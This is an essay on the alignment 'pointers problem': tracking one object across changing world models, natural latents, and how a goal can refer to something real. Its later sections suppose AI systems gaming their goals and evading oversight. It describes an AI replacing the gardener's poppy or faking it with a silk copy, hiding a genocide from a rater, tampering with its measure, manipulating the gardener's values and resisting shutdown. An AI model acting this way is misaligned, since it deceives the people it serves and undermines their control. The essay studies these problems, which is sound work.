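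The most direct challenge to Markov blankets is Pearson's (2026) *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* The Gray-Scott model simulates two chemicals that spread through a flat dish and react, forming spots under the right conditions. The spots grow, stretch and divide, and compete for the chemical that feeds them until some die. Pearson asked whether a spot's boundary makes its inside independent of its surroundings, as a Markov blanket should.

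He used 96,315 observations of spots, taken from 500 moments in one long run. For each, he measured the average concentration in the middle of the spot and in a ring just outside it. The two averages shared about 0.11 bits of information. This rose to about 0.19 bits once he took account of how fast the chemicals were flowing across the boundary. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so knowing it makes each side easier to work out from the other. When he took account of the concentrations at the boundary instead of the flow, the figure fell only to 0.09 bits.

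A thicker boundary did work. Pearson took a band around each spot, summarised the chemicals in it, and measured how much information the middle of the spot still gave about the dish just beyond the band. He did the same for disks of equal size with no spot. The table gives the remaining information in bits. A spot's radius is about 21 pixels.

| Width of the band | Around a spot | Around an empty disk |
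|---|---|---|
| No band, only the flow across the boundary | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 pixels | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 pixels | 0.05 | 0 |
| 24 pixels | 0 | 0 |

A band about as wide as the spot's radius screens off its inside, but a slightly thinner one does the same for an empty patch of the dish. Having a blanket therefore doesn't make something an object. Beck and Ramstead would agree, since they added their preference for simple descriptions for this reason. Pearson didn't test their algorithm, and he looked at single moments, while their blankets apply to whole histories. His result is stronger evidence against any method that assumes a thin surface is a blanket than it is against theirs.

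For these spots, Wentworth's gap between the object and the far-away variables would have to be about one radius wide before it removed the information that Pearson measured. But the earlier test for ruling out half a flower works only if the gap is much thinner than the flower. These requirements conflict unless air near a petal erases detail over a much shorter distance than the chemicals in this dish do, which it may.

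Pearson still had to follow the spots, and his program links them from frame to frame much as the droplet trackers do. The linking works well, partly because a spot usually moves only about 3% of its radius in 14 time units. The program counts a split as a division only if both spots last more than 50 time units, because a spot sometimes pinches in the middle and then recovers.

### Could any of these take a drawing?

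None of these methods starts from a user's line around one object. Their prospects with Wentworth's other requirements differ:

| Method | Turnover | Growth | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a familiar pattern | Yes, in principle | Only into forms it already knows | No |
| Local transfer entropy | Yes | Shows the object but doesn't link its stages | Not after a collision |
| Patterns whose parts make one another probable | Yes | Yes, if each stage makes the next more likely | Yes, in principle, by their histories |
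| Moving blankets | Yes, for the flame | The cell's parts got new labels | Not tested |

The moving-blanket program would be the easiest to adapt. Its model already includes probabilities for the labels at the first step, so a programmer could set them from the drawing, with everything inside the line labelled as inside or boundary. The pointer would then return

$$R_t = \{\, i : \omega_i(t) \text{ is "inside" or "boundary"} \,\}.$$

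Fixing the first labels wouldn't be enough. In Newton's cradle, the solution in which the object jumps from left to right is fully consistent with a line around the left-hand ball. The programmer would also have to stop the label from changing when the object takes a new form, perhaps by allowing one object several roles, as in the fuse's environment. Nobody appears to have tried either change.

The size of the calculation is less of a problem than it was for Biehl's entities. In Possati's version, the work in each round is proportional to

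$$T \times N \times d^2$$

for $T$ time steps, $N$ elements and $d$ coarse variables. Suppose we divide a garden of 200 cubic metres into cubes a millimetre wide, record them once a minute for a week, and allow a thousand objects with four variables each. One round would then take about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or roughly nine hours on a computer that performs a billion billion a second. Working atom by atom at every femtosecond would be hopeless, but the pointer doesn't need that much detail to draw a box around a poppy. A larger search would probably also have more bad solutions to get stuck in, and the program sometimes chose the ashes over the flame on a fuse with only 200 points.

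Pearson's spots would be a good first test for an adapted version. They move, grow, divide and look alike, and his linking program could supply the right answers. A user would outline one spot, and the code would have to find it again after its neighbours had divided.

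## Does the pointer survive a new world model?

A pointer to a flower might have to outlast the model it was written for, whereas a program that followed one of Pearson's spots would deal with the same two chemicals throughout. Suppose the programmer has a working pointer for the molecular garden, and someone replaces the simulator with one that uses quantum fields, where particles are disturbances in fields that fill all of space. The old table had a row for every atom, but the new one describes the state of the fields and has no rows for atoms. The pointer is supposed to return a set of atoms, $R_t$, so it now has nothing to return.

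A pointer that returned a region of space would do a little better, because the fields occupy the same space as the atoms did. But the code still has to locate the region, and if it does that by reading the positions of molecules, it will stop working too.

The replacement needn't involve new physics. People who simulate large molecules often save time by treating a few water molecules as a single bead, which would also remove the entries the pointer relies on. Either kind of replacement changes the model's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world.

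The programmer could translate the old pointer into the new model, or write a pointer general enough to run again on any model. Wentworth's boundary is general in this way because his definition mentions only variables and the information they carry about one another. Someone would still have to transfer the user's drawing to the new model and decide which of the new variables count as far away. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the pointer would find the same flower in the new model as it did in the old one.

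### Diamonds without carbon atoms

The best-known example of the problem uses diamond, which is simpler than a flower. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

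Suppose the machine's programmers know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei. In the machine's model, each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. To measure diamond, the code counts the type-6 entries whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 entries. Then experiments reveal that atoms have parts. The accurate model has entries for protons, neutrons and electrons, but none of type 6, so the code counts zero however much diamond there is.

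A person would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would go on counting carbon atoms. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says nobody has a formula for it.

The article also describes what could happen if the machine couldn't change its ontology and had to explain the new experiments using atoms alone. The simplest explanation might be a universe of atoms containing a giant computer, also made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the machine's webcam. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in that imagined outer universe. This is worse than an error message, because a flower pointer with the same fault would keep referring to a poppy in a garden that doesn't exist.

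Even the sensible repair leaves open which nuclei count as carbon. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, about 1% have seven and a very few have eight. All of them form the same chemical bonds, so a jeweller would count them all. But a programmer who defined carbon as six protons and six neutrons would exclude the rest. Since a diamond atom needs four neighbours that also qualify, about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would no longer count as diamond. The old definition can't settle this, because it was written before anyone knew about neutrons.

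One commenter on the article thought the problem came largely from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to define it directly in terms of the model's parts, which the commenter considered a dead end anyway. If the machine had instead learned from its observations what a word refers to, it could repeat the same learning process to find the referent again under a new physical theory. This reply is reasonable, and it favours pointers that can be rerun over pointers that need translating, but it assumes that the learning process would find the same referent both times.

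Arbital similarly suggests that a program could search each new model for things with the right structure, such as units that each bind to four others like themselves in a tetrahedron. That might well find diamond, but it wouldn't find one particular diamond, for the same reason that a description of poppies doesn't pick out one poppy.

### The corridor with an extra place

Peter de Blanc (2011) proposed a formula in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, though only for very small models. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state.

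Let $O_0$ be the old model and $O_1$ the new one. The agent's goal is a utility function $U$ that assigns a number to every state of $O_0$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from each state of $O_1$ to a probability distribution over the states of $O_0$. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

A good map should make the two models behave alike, so de Blanc also uses a second map, $\psi$, from the old model to the new one. (He writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, though it needn't be a true inverse.) With both maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent translates the new model's current state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back.

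He measures the errors with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities are $p_i$ and the approximate ones are $q_i$, this is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they differ. Let $T^x$ be the table of probabilities for moving between states when the agent takes action $x$, and let $A$ be the table of probabilities for what it observes in each state. Following de Blanc's description, the maps should minimise

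$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi),$$

where $D$ for two tables is the sum over their columns. The first two terms ask how well the old model can stand in for the new one, and the last two ask the reverse.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk past either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. Most people would say it should still go to the right-hand end. De Blanc allows that it could conceivably stop one place short, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

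His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. It found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this $\phi$:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

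The ends map to the ends, and the new middle place maps almost equally to the two old middle places. The right-hand end keeps its value of 1 and everywhere else has a value of 0, as most people would want. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the third of the four old places, the fourth of the five new places would be worth 1 and the middle one 0.496.

The translation in the other direction is less exact. Old place 2 becomes new place 2 with probability 0.715 and new place 3 with probability 0.270, and old place 3 is nearly its mirror image. So if the agent stands in the middle of the new corridor and uses the old model to predict a step to the right, the correct place gets only a 36% chance, and the end of the corridor gets 50%. That error contributes about 1.5 bits to the total. Some error is unavoidable, since a corridor of five places can't be mapped exactly onto one of four.

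In principle, the same map could translate a pointer. For each cubic millimetre of the garden, the programmer would define a utility of 1 if the flower occupies it and 0 if it doesn't. The new model would then give the probability that each cubic millimetre contains part of the flower.

The map would be too large for this to work. It needs an entry for every pair of old and new states, which is 20 for the corridors. One toy flower with 1,000 bits of structure has about $10^{301}$ states, so a map between two models of it would have more than $10^{600}$ entries. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also leaves open how to handle continuous states or time steps of different lengths, and the two garden simulators would probably have both.

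The map may also fail to distinguish individuals, because it depends only on how the models behave and what the agent observes. If two poppies behave alike, and nothing the agent sees or does tells them apart, a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. Swapping them wouldn't matter if the agent just wanted two poppies in the garden, but it would make a pointer to one of them refer to the other.

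### Natural latents

De Blanc introduces the problem using the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and a quantum model may contain no clearly defined atoms. Yet physicists kept the concept of temperature when they changed theories. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a reason why some concepts should carry over like this.

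They consider a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the movements of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in another chunk some distance away. The temperature therefore contains all the information the chunks share and nothing else.

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that people infer rather than observe directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable things, such as the two chunks, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are conditionally independent given $\Lambda$, just as two noisy copies of a bit are independent given the original.

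The other is redundancy, which means that each observable alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

In practice both conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error in each, measured in bits.

Wentworth's summary $f(X)$ had to contain all the information the flower carries about the far garden. A natural latent must also be recoverable from the far garden, and this extra requirement makes it possible to translate the latent from one world model to another.

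### Why a natural latent can be translated

Suppose Alice models the world with molecules and Bob models it with quantum fields. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could calculate hers. She knows only that they make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, that they divide the observations into $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same way, and that both latents satisfy mediation.

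The theorem is that Alice has this guarantee if her latent is natural, and only if it is.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Alice's latent is either 0 or 1, and that Bob's leaves some doubt about it. Say that for one value of Bob's latent, Alice's has a 30% chance of being 1. By redundancy, $X_1$ reveals Alice's value and so does $X_2$. But by mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once Bob's latent is known. They would then give different answers with probability

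$$2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42.$$

They can't give different answers, because both reveal the same thing. So the chance must be 0% or 100%, and Bob's latent determines which.

The converse also holds. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $X_1$ is known. If Alice's guarantee covers every choice Bob could make, it covers this one, so her latent must be a function of $X_1$. The same argument applies to $X_2$, so her latent satisfies redundancy.

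The result holds up when the conditions are slightly wrong. If Bob's latent misses mediation by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and Alice's misses redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

bits of doubt about hers. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same winner, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of doubt about the winner of the other, so the coin's bias must determine the winner to within about 0.12 bits.

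If both Alice's and Bob's latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information. This is the strongest form of the result, and it would explain why people with different theories of heat can discuss the temperature of a room.

The assumption about predictions requires Alice and Bob to agree only about the two observables in question. They may disagree about other things, as supporters of different physical theories usually do.

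The theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent contains Alice's, but Bob's latent might be the complete state of every physical field in the garden. Few people doubted that this state determines where the flower is. The theorem doesn't give the function that calculates the flower's location from that state, and finding that function could be as hard as the original puzzle. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words go with which latents.

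### One flower on two days

Wentworth and Lorell mention a case that fits a flower well, though they don't discuss flowers. In some systems, one part stays the same over a certain period while another gets thoroughly scrambled. The lasting part is then a natural latent between the system's state at the start and its state at the end. Either state is enough to determine it, and once it is known, the scrambled details at the start give no further information about those at the end.

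Let $X_1$ be a detailed scan of the poppy on Monday and $X_2$ a scan on Tuesday, fine enough to show its cells but not its molecules. A molecular simulator and a quantum one should predict the same scans. The water molecules move around overnight, but the pattern of veins stays the same. If nothing else links the two scans, the veins are a natural latent, even if their molecules are replaced, because the pattern doesn't depend on which molecules are in it. Then, by the theorem, if a quantum model's latent variables account for the similarity between the two scans, they determine the veins.

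Storing the flower's pattern of veins in the pointer, instead of a list of molecules, could help a programmer find the flower when the new simulator arrives. The pointer would look for the region of the new garden that contains the same pattern.

The structure has to be quite durable. The toy flower whose bits each have a 10% chance of flipping has no apparent good natural latent. If the programmer uses Monday's bits as the latent, Tuesday's scan leaves 469 bits of uncertainty about them. With no latent, nothing explains the 531 bits that the two scans share. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent requires the observables to obey some strict constraint, such as always agreeing about the veins, and to be otherwise independent, but gradual change breaks that constraint.

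A real vein has an advantage because it consists of many cells. Suppose 1,000 either-or facts describe the flower's veins. Each fact shows up in nine cells a day, and each cell has a 10% chance of showing it incorrectly, with errors independent across cells and days. One day's scan then leaves only about 5 bits of uncertainty about all 1,000 facts together. By the theorem, any other model that fully explains the link between the two days must determine the facts to within about 9 bits.

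| What the flower preserves | Candidate latent | Link between the days left unexplained | Doubt left after one scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits, each with a 10% chance of flipping | None | 531 bits | 0 bits |
| The same | Monday's bits | 0 bits | Up to 469 bits |
| 1,000 facts, each shown by nine cells a day | The facts | 0 bits | About 5 bits |

Real cells would complicate this example. A cell that is out of line on Monday is usually still out of line on Tuesday, which would make the two scans correlated in a way the veins don't explain.

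Longer periods are harder, because a latent that is natural across the poppy's whole life would have to be readable from the bud, the bloom and the capsule. The capsule has no petals, so the latent can't include the petals' veins. But the bud and the bloom share those veins, so a latent without them fails mediation. The poppy therefore has no natural latent for its whole life. It might have a series of natural latents, each covering a few days and overlapping with the next, and the pointer would have to pass from one to the next without switching to a neighbouring flower.

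On this approach, the programmer's choice of observables determines whether the pointer specifies a kind of flower or an individual one. Two large groups of different poppies share whatever is typical of poppies, while two scans of one poppy also share the pattern of its veins. DNA is more specific than the kind but less specific than the individual flower, because the rest of the plant has the same DNA.

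To compare Monday's scan of the poppy with Tuesday's, we must already know which part of Tuesday's garden to scan, which is the pointer problem again. The code could try many regions and choose the one that shares the most lasting structure with Monday's scan. The geranium would share little with the poppy beyond what all plants have in common. This would probably work in easy cases, but it closely resembles Wentworth's search for a boundary and has many of the same difficulties with fallen petals and exact copies.

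This kind of circularity doesn't always prevent a solution. Many clustering programs start with a guess about which points belong to a cluster, use those points to estimate the cluster's properties, and then use the estimate to improve the guess. Beck and Ramstead's program alternated between labels and coarse variables in much the same way. Such methods often settle on a small number of stable answers, and a good drawing might be enough to start the code near the right one.

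### Can one atom show that it belongs to a dog?

The redundancy condition is hard to meet. One commenter on Wentworth's work pointed out that an atom in a dog could just as easily be in a cat or an elephant. If the observables are single atoms, "this is a dog" can't be inferred from any one of them, so it isn't a natural latent. Larger pieces help, particularly if they contain DNA. But the commenter also imagined a tiny machine in which every atom has a planned position. Its current task might depend on how all its arms are arranged, so it couldn't be inferred from any single arm.

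The theory's inventors accept that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. They would prefer a condition such as that most random samples of 2% of the atoms reveal the dog. The obvious way to formalize this fails because of a trick from cryptography. Suppose one record holds the result of a fair coin toss, and another holds whether the toss matches a secret bit. Each record alone is random, but together they reveal the secret. More elaborate versions can hide a great deal of information so that any 2% of the parts reveals all of it and any single part reveals nothing. Each part must then hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting how much a part can hold might fix the problem, but this is still a conjecture.

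The objection is weaker for a pointer to one flower, because the observables are scans of the whole flower on different days, and those scans show its veins.

### Do an agent's aims decide what counts as a thing?

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when two minds share a concept, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. In his example, two systems look at the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera, and only the first is likely to form a concept of blue.

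Harwood's main example compares two programs that differ only in their goals. Each sees a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, and can move a cursor and flip the colour of the square it is on. The first program scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. The second scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the four-by-four block in the middle. With enough memory, either could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares. If memory is limited, Harwood expects the first to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to form "rim" and "middle".

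Wentworth replied that an environment has a definite set of natural abstractions, and that an agent with narrow aims may use only some of them. An agent capable of pursuing many different aims would need nearly all of them to reason correctly without an extreme amount of computation. Otherwise, it would have to simulate everything in full detail or use other concepts and make mistakes. He added that if capable agents with different aims failed to converge on the same abstractions, this would count against his hypothesis. Harwood said the answer cleared up a lot for him.

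The grid is a poor test of natural latents in particular. It starts out random, so knowing one square doesn't help predict any other, and there is no shared information for a latent to capture. The "top half" exists only in the scoring rule. In a garden, you can predict a lot about a poppy on Tuesday from its state on Monday, regardless of what anyone values.

Harwood's point does apply to the choice of observables. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob both predict the same two things, but an agent may have no reason to predict the veins of a petal. A bee might do very well with a model in which all open poppies are interchangeable. Such an agent would have a usable concept of poppies but not of this particular poppy, and the theorem does not imply otherwise.

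### From gases to ordinary objects

Another critic, writing in 2023, liked the general idea but doubted that it extended beyond simple physics. It works very well for energy in a gas. After a long time, nobody can predict a particular molecule's speed any better than the average energy allows, unless they can simulate the gas exactly. So even a vastly superior mind would need the concept of energy, or something equivalent. The critic hoped that windows and trees might be similar, but found that Wentworth's main theorem at the time applied only to infinitely many variables, while the world has a finite number of windows.

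The 2025 theorem resolves the objection about infinity, since it needs only two observables and bounds the error, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about windows. Wentworth and Lorell do calculations only for the coin, and describe their other examples (a gas, a die and a system with a lasting part) as informal. They also say that a natural latent doesn't always exist. Nobody seems to have measured how closely any ordinary object meets the two conditions, and for a flower that measurement matters more than another theorem.

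Later results have mostly extended the mathematics. One researcher has announced exact formulas for variables that follow a joint bell curve, with the proofs to come, and observed that information theorists had characterised the conditions for a natural latent about fifty years earlier. In the bell-curve case, if a petal's width on Monday predicts its width on Tuesday well but imperfectly, no exact natural latent connects the two widths. Others have extended the theory to the kind of information that Doubrovinski uses, which depends on the length of the shortest program. Progress may be slow partly because few people work on the theory. According to the *Natural Abstractions* entry in a regular survey of AI safety research, the number is equivalent to one to ten full-time researchers.

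*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by someone learning the theory, criticizes the theory's standard examples, which include gases, biased coins, teacups, trees and dogs in general, as too few and too loosely connected to the mathematics. The author wants a better treatment of the difference between a category and an instance, and proposes a list of concepts for testing each new piece of theory. The list pairs balls in general with one ball called Bluey, and dogs in general with a dog called Fido. It also includes oranges, a container of gas, monogamy and consciousness. The author hasn't yet started on parts and wholes, which a pointer would need to distinguish a petal from a flower.

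A July 2026 follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, argues that "this ball" is as much a latent variable as "balls in general". People don't observe the ball directly, but infer a single ball that would explain the patches of colour and pressure they receive. The author adds that natural latents are hard to find and are specific to an environment, so a mind that had never encountered balls wouldn't already have the concept.

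Neither post constructs a natural latent for Bluey, which should be one of the easier cases because a ball keeps its shape and scratches from one day to the next. Fido is much more like the poppy, because he grows from a puppy into a dog.

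## What does this mean for giving an AI a goal?

A pointer finds the poppy, while a goal also says what should happen to it. Suppose the gardener goes away for a week and asks an AI to keep this poppy alive. The AI controls a small robot, and the gardener looks at a camera picture of the pot every evening. The AI considers three plans and predicts these chances for the end of the week:

| Plan | This poppy is alive | Some poppy in the pot is alive | The picture shows a healthy poppy | The gardener believes the poppy is alive |
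|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and shade the poppy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Let it die and plant a similar one | 0% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Let it die and put up a silk copy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99% |

An AI will water the gardener's poppy only if its goal refers to that particular poppy. If its goal is a good picture or a contented gardener, its best plan is to use the silk copy. If its goal is about poppies in general, its best plan is to replace the plant.

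We can write the goal with a condition score $C$, which is high when the flower in the pointer's region $R_t$ is doing well:

$$G_t = C(s_t, R_t),$$

with $G_t = 0$ if the pointer returns an error. The AI doesn't know the full state $s_t$, so it has to choose the plan with the highest expected $G_t$ according to its own model. It is still relying on an estimate, but on an estimate of the flower. The silk copy gains nothing by this measure, because the AI predicts that the flower behind it will be dead.

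### Valuing what you can't see

In *The Pointers Problem*, a post from later in 2020, Wentworth argues that most of what people value is like the poppy. People infer trees, cars and other people from light and sound, so these things are latent variables in their models of the world. But people care about the actual state of these things, not their estimate of it. If someone you know went missing ten years ago, you can hope they are living happily, even though you may never find out.

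Wentworth represents a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world and a utility function $u$, which depends on the model's variables $X$. The person chooses the action with the highest expected utility. They don't need to calculate $u(X)$ in full, only how it would change with the things their action affects. This is how someone can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or even think about. The two quantities to keep apart are

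$$u(X) \quad\text{and}\quad E[u(X) \mid \text{what the person knows}].$$

The person wants the quantity on the left to be high, but an AI can raise the one on the right by showing them pleasant pictures.

Unfortunately, $X$ may include things that don't exist. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe they are. If there are no ghosts, the real world contains nothing for that part of $u$ to depend on. Wentworth calls it a "type error" to talk about satisfying such values outside the person's model, as when a programmer gives a function the wrong kind of input.

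The pointers problem is to work out which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do. It also includes defining "correspond". Wentworth is confident that some latent variables have a counterpart. Examining one tree reveals something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model could discover the pattern that people call "tree".

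### Three ways of asking that fail

Wentworth's main example is an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person dislikes seeing genocide in the news, and choose worlds where the killing stays hidden.

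The AI could describe its possible actions instead, and ask the person to rank those. That would work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited computing power. A real person can't predict all the effects of a complicated action, and may get some wrong. They may not even be able to represent the action in their model. Wentworth points out that people before modern science might have had no way to think about genetic engineering.

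Watching what the person does isn't enough either, because behaviour depends only on their estimates. If the gardener waters a silk poppy every morning, the AI can't tell whether they like silk poppies or have mistaken this one for a real poppy. The AI also can't learn from behaviour how much someone values the happiness of people their choices never affect.

### The person's model or the AI's?

The AI has to evaluate the goal in some model. Suppose the gardener believes that a vital spirit keeps plants alive, that music strengthens this spirit, and that too much water drowns it. They ask the AI to keep the poppy's spirit strong. If the AI plans with the gardener's model, it plays music to a poppy that is dying from lack of water. If it uses its own, much better model of plant biology, it can predict what the poppy needs, but the request has no meaning in that model because no variable corresponds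 to a spirit.

Wentworth describes this as being caught between "a rock and a hard place". The person's model may be wrong about the world, while the variables the person cares about may not exist in the AI's model. The machine whose goal was to make diamond had the second problem when its model stopped listing carbon atoms. Even giving the AI a perfect model wouldn't help, because the goal depends on the person's model, which the AI's designers can't choose.

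Most people would say that the gardener in this case meant the poppy's health. They are probably right, and this shows that a goal can be meaningful even if it rests on a false theory. But people make this judgment without a rule, and an AI would need some way to make it reliably. If a goal is about ghosts, there may be nothing similar to replace them with.

In 2020, Wentworth thought the pointer problem was the main conceptual barrier to making AI pursue the right goals. His one major exception was an AI that only imitates people, which he thought had mostly different problems.

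### What would a solved flower puzzle supply?

A working pointer would bring two large gains. The gardener's goal would refer to something the AI can't change by altering a picture or a belief, and it would stay attached to this poppy even when a similar one is easier to look after.

But the garden puzzle is easier than the gardener's request. It assumes a complete simulation whose variables the programmer understands. An AI's model consists of numbers learned in training, none of them labelled as the position of a molecule. The AI is also uncertain about the real garden, so it would need to run the pointer on many possible states and weigh the results. And the user in the puzzle draws the line directly in the simulation, whereas the gardener points at a real plant and the AI has to work out which part of its model represents that plant.

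The puzzle also assumes that the flower exists when the user draws a line around it. It allows an error after the flower has rotted, but it doesn't cover a user who points to something that never existed. The pointer also doesn't provide the score for the flower's condition. That score can be simple for a poppy, if the user only wants it to be alive, but people want more complicated things for each other.

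The pointer would also have to meet stricter requirements if it were used as a goal. Two pointers that disagree about a few borderline cells can both meet Wentworth's standard, but an AI that searches for the best plan may find one in which the disagreement matters. If a scrap of the poppy's tissue growing in a dish counts as the same flower under the pointer, keeping the scrap alive might be the surest way to get a high score. A boundary that includes fallen petals could lead the AI to preserve petals on the soil. A pointer that works well on ordinary flowers could therefore fail once an AI starts rearranging the garden to raise its score.

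### Demski's variations

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thought readers of Wentworth's post were conflating several problems. All of them relate to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working well once someone optimises it. Demski takes the law to mean that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough.

Some of the difficulty comes from people's limited ability to think. Nobody can look at a whole world, or even a good summary of one, so a person might approve a plan that they would reject if they understood it fully. Demski calls this the problem of amplified values and asks what it would mean for a person to evaluate their values better than they can now. Wentworth replied that people probably never evaluate their values at all, and instead compare actions that differ in fairly simple ways. On this view, amplification should help them compare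 actions with more complicated effects.

A designer could give the AI the goal of helping the gardener with whatever the gardener wants, without specifying the gardener's values. Demski calls this a compressed pointer, because it can be much simpler than the values it refers to. The AI then has to learn those values, but the gardener's behaviour may not determine them. Watering the poppy every day fits a gardener who wants it to live and chooses sensibly, but also one who wants it to die and consistently chooses badly. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's argument that preferring simple explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity, so the AI needs prior assumptions about people, like those people use to understand one another.

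Demski also distinguishes two ways an AI might cheat. It might interfere with its own measure of success, or change what the gardener wants, for example by persuading them to stop caring about the poppy. One proposal is that the AI should, at each moment, serve the values the gardener has at that moment, so that it gains nothing by changing them later. Its goal would then shift whenever those values did. Fixing the goal permanently when the gardener switches the AI on would be more stable, but the AI might then resist a gardener who changed their mind and tried to switch it off.

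The part closest to Wentworth's post is about mismatched ontologies. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden cause, though many psychologists see it as a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people could only think of depression as one thing, and an AI's more detailed model had no single variable for it. The AI shouldn't just convince people that depression has been cured, and it would do badly if it went back to their cruder model.

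Wentworth proposes translating between the models as faithfully as possible. Demski thinks this is almost right, but a good translation may not exist, and the AI should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. He would start from the beliefs of the person who wants help. That person can believe that someone else tracks depression better than they do, such as a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of it. So the AI should use models that, according to people's own beliefs, track the things they care about well. The AI should aim for its estimate to match the truth, because if it aimed to match the person's estimate, it could succeed by fooling them.

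Demski's proposal suits the poppy, because a gardener could reasonably trust a soil probe over their own impression of the petals and would want the AI to do the same. But the AI might find it easier to win the gardener's trust than to deserve it, so the proposal still depends on solving the problem of manipulation.

Demski also defends the ghost example, which some readers found unconvincing. One objected that a person who learns there are no ghosts would carry on with their other values, such as protecting their family. Demski describes someone whose reasons for honesty, hard work and not killing relatives all involve keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. After learning there are no ghosts, they would eventually settle on some new view, but they don't now trust that it would be a good one. They would want help thinking it through, so an AI that just predicted their first reaction would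 serve them badly.

### Knowing about the flower and caring about it

Another commenter objected that Wentworth had combined the problem of finding what a concept refers to with the problem of building a training signal that selects a concept the AI already has. You and an alien could talk until you agreed on exactly what "human happiness" refers to, and the alien may still not care whether anyone is happy. The commenter added that the second problem depends heavily on the learner. One alien might obey any clear sentence, another might need rewards for good examples, and a third might need brain surgery.

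Wentworth answered that the existence of a matching concept is only part of the pointers problem. If the AI has variables for human happiness, a pointer to them is possible, but somebody still has to specify which variables they are. He thought the commenter's cases all shared the difficulty of specifying the right thing and nothing else. The sentence must cover whatever the first alien wouldn't guess, the examples must reward what we actually want, and the surgeon must find the right neurons. He treated getting the alien to follow the specification as a further problem, outside the pointers problem.

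The commenter's distinction still matters, because solving one half of the problem may do little for the other. Suppose an AI already has one variable for the poppy's condition and another for what the gardener will see on camera. The gardener trains it for 1,000 evenings, rewarding it whenever the picture looks healthy. The picture is accurate on all but one evening, when a smear on the lens makes a wilted poppy look fresh. Predicting reward from the picture works on all 1,000 evenings, and predicting it from the poppy's condition works on 999, so the training signal slightly favours the wrong variable even though the AI has the right one.

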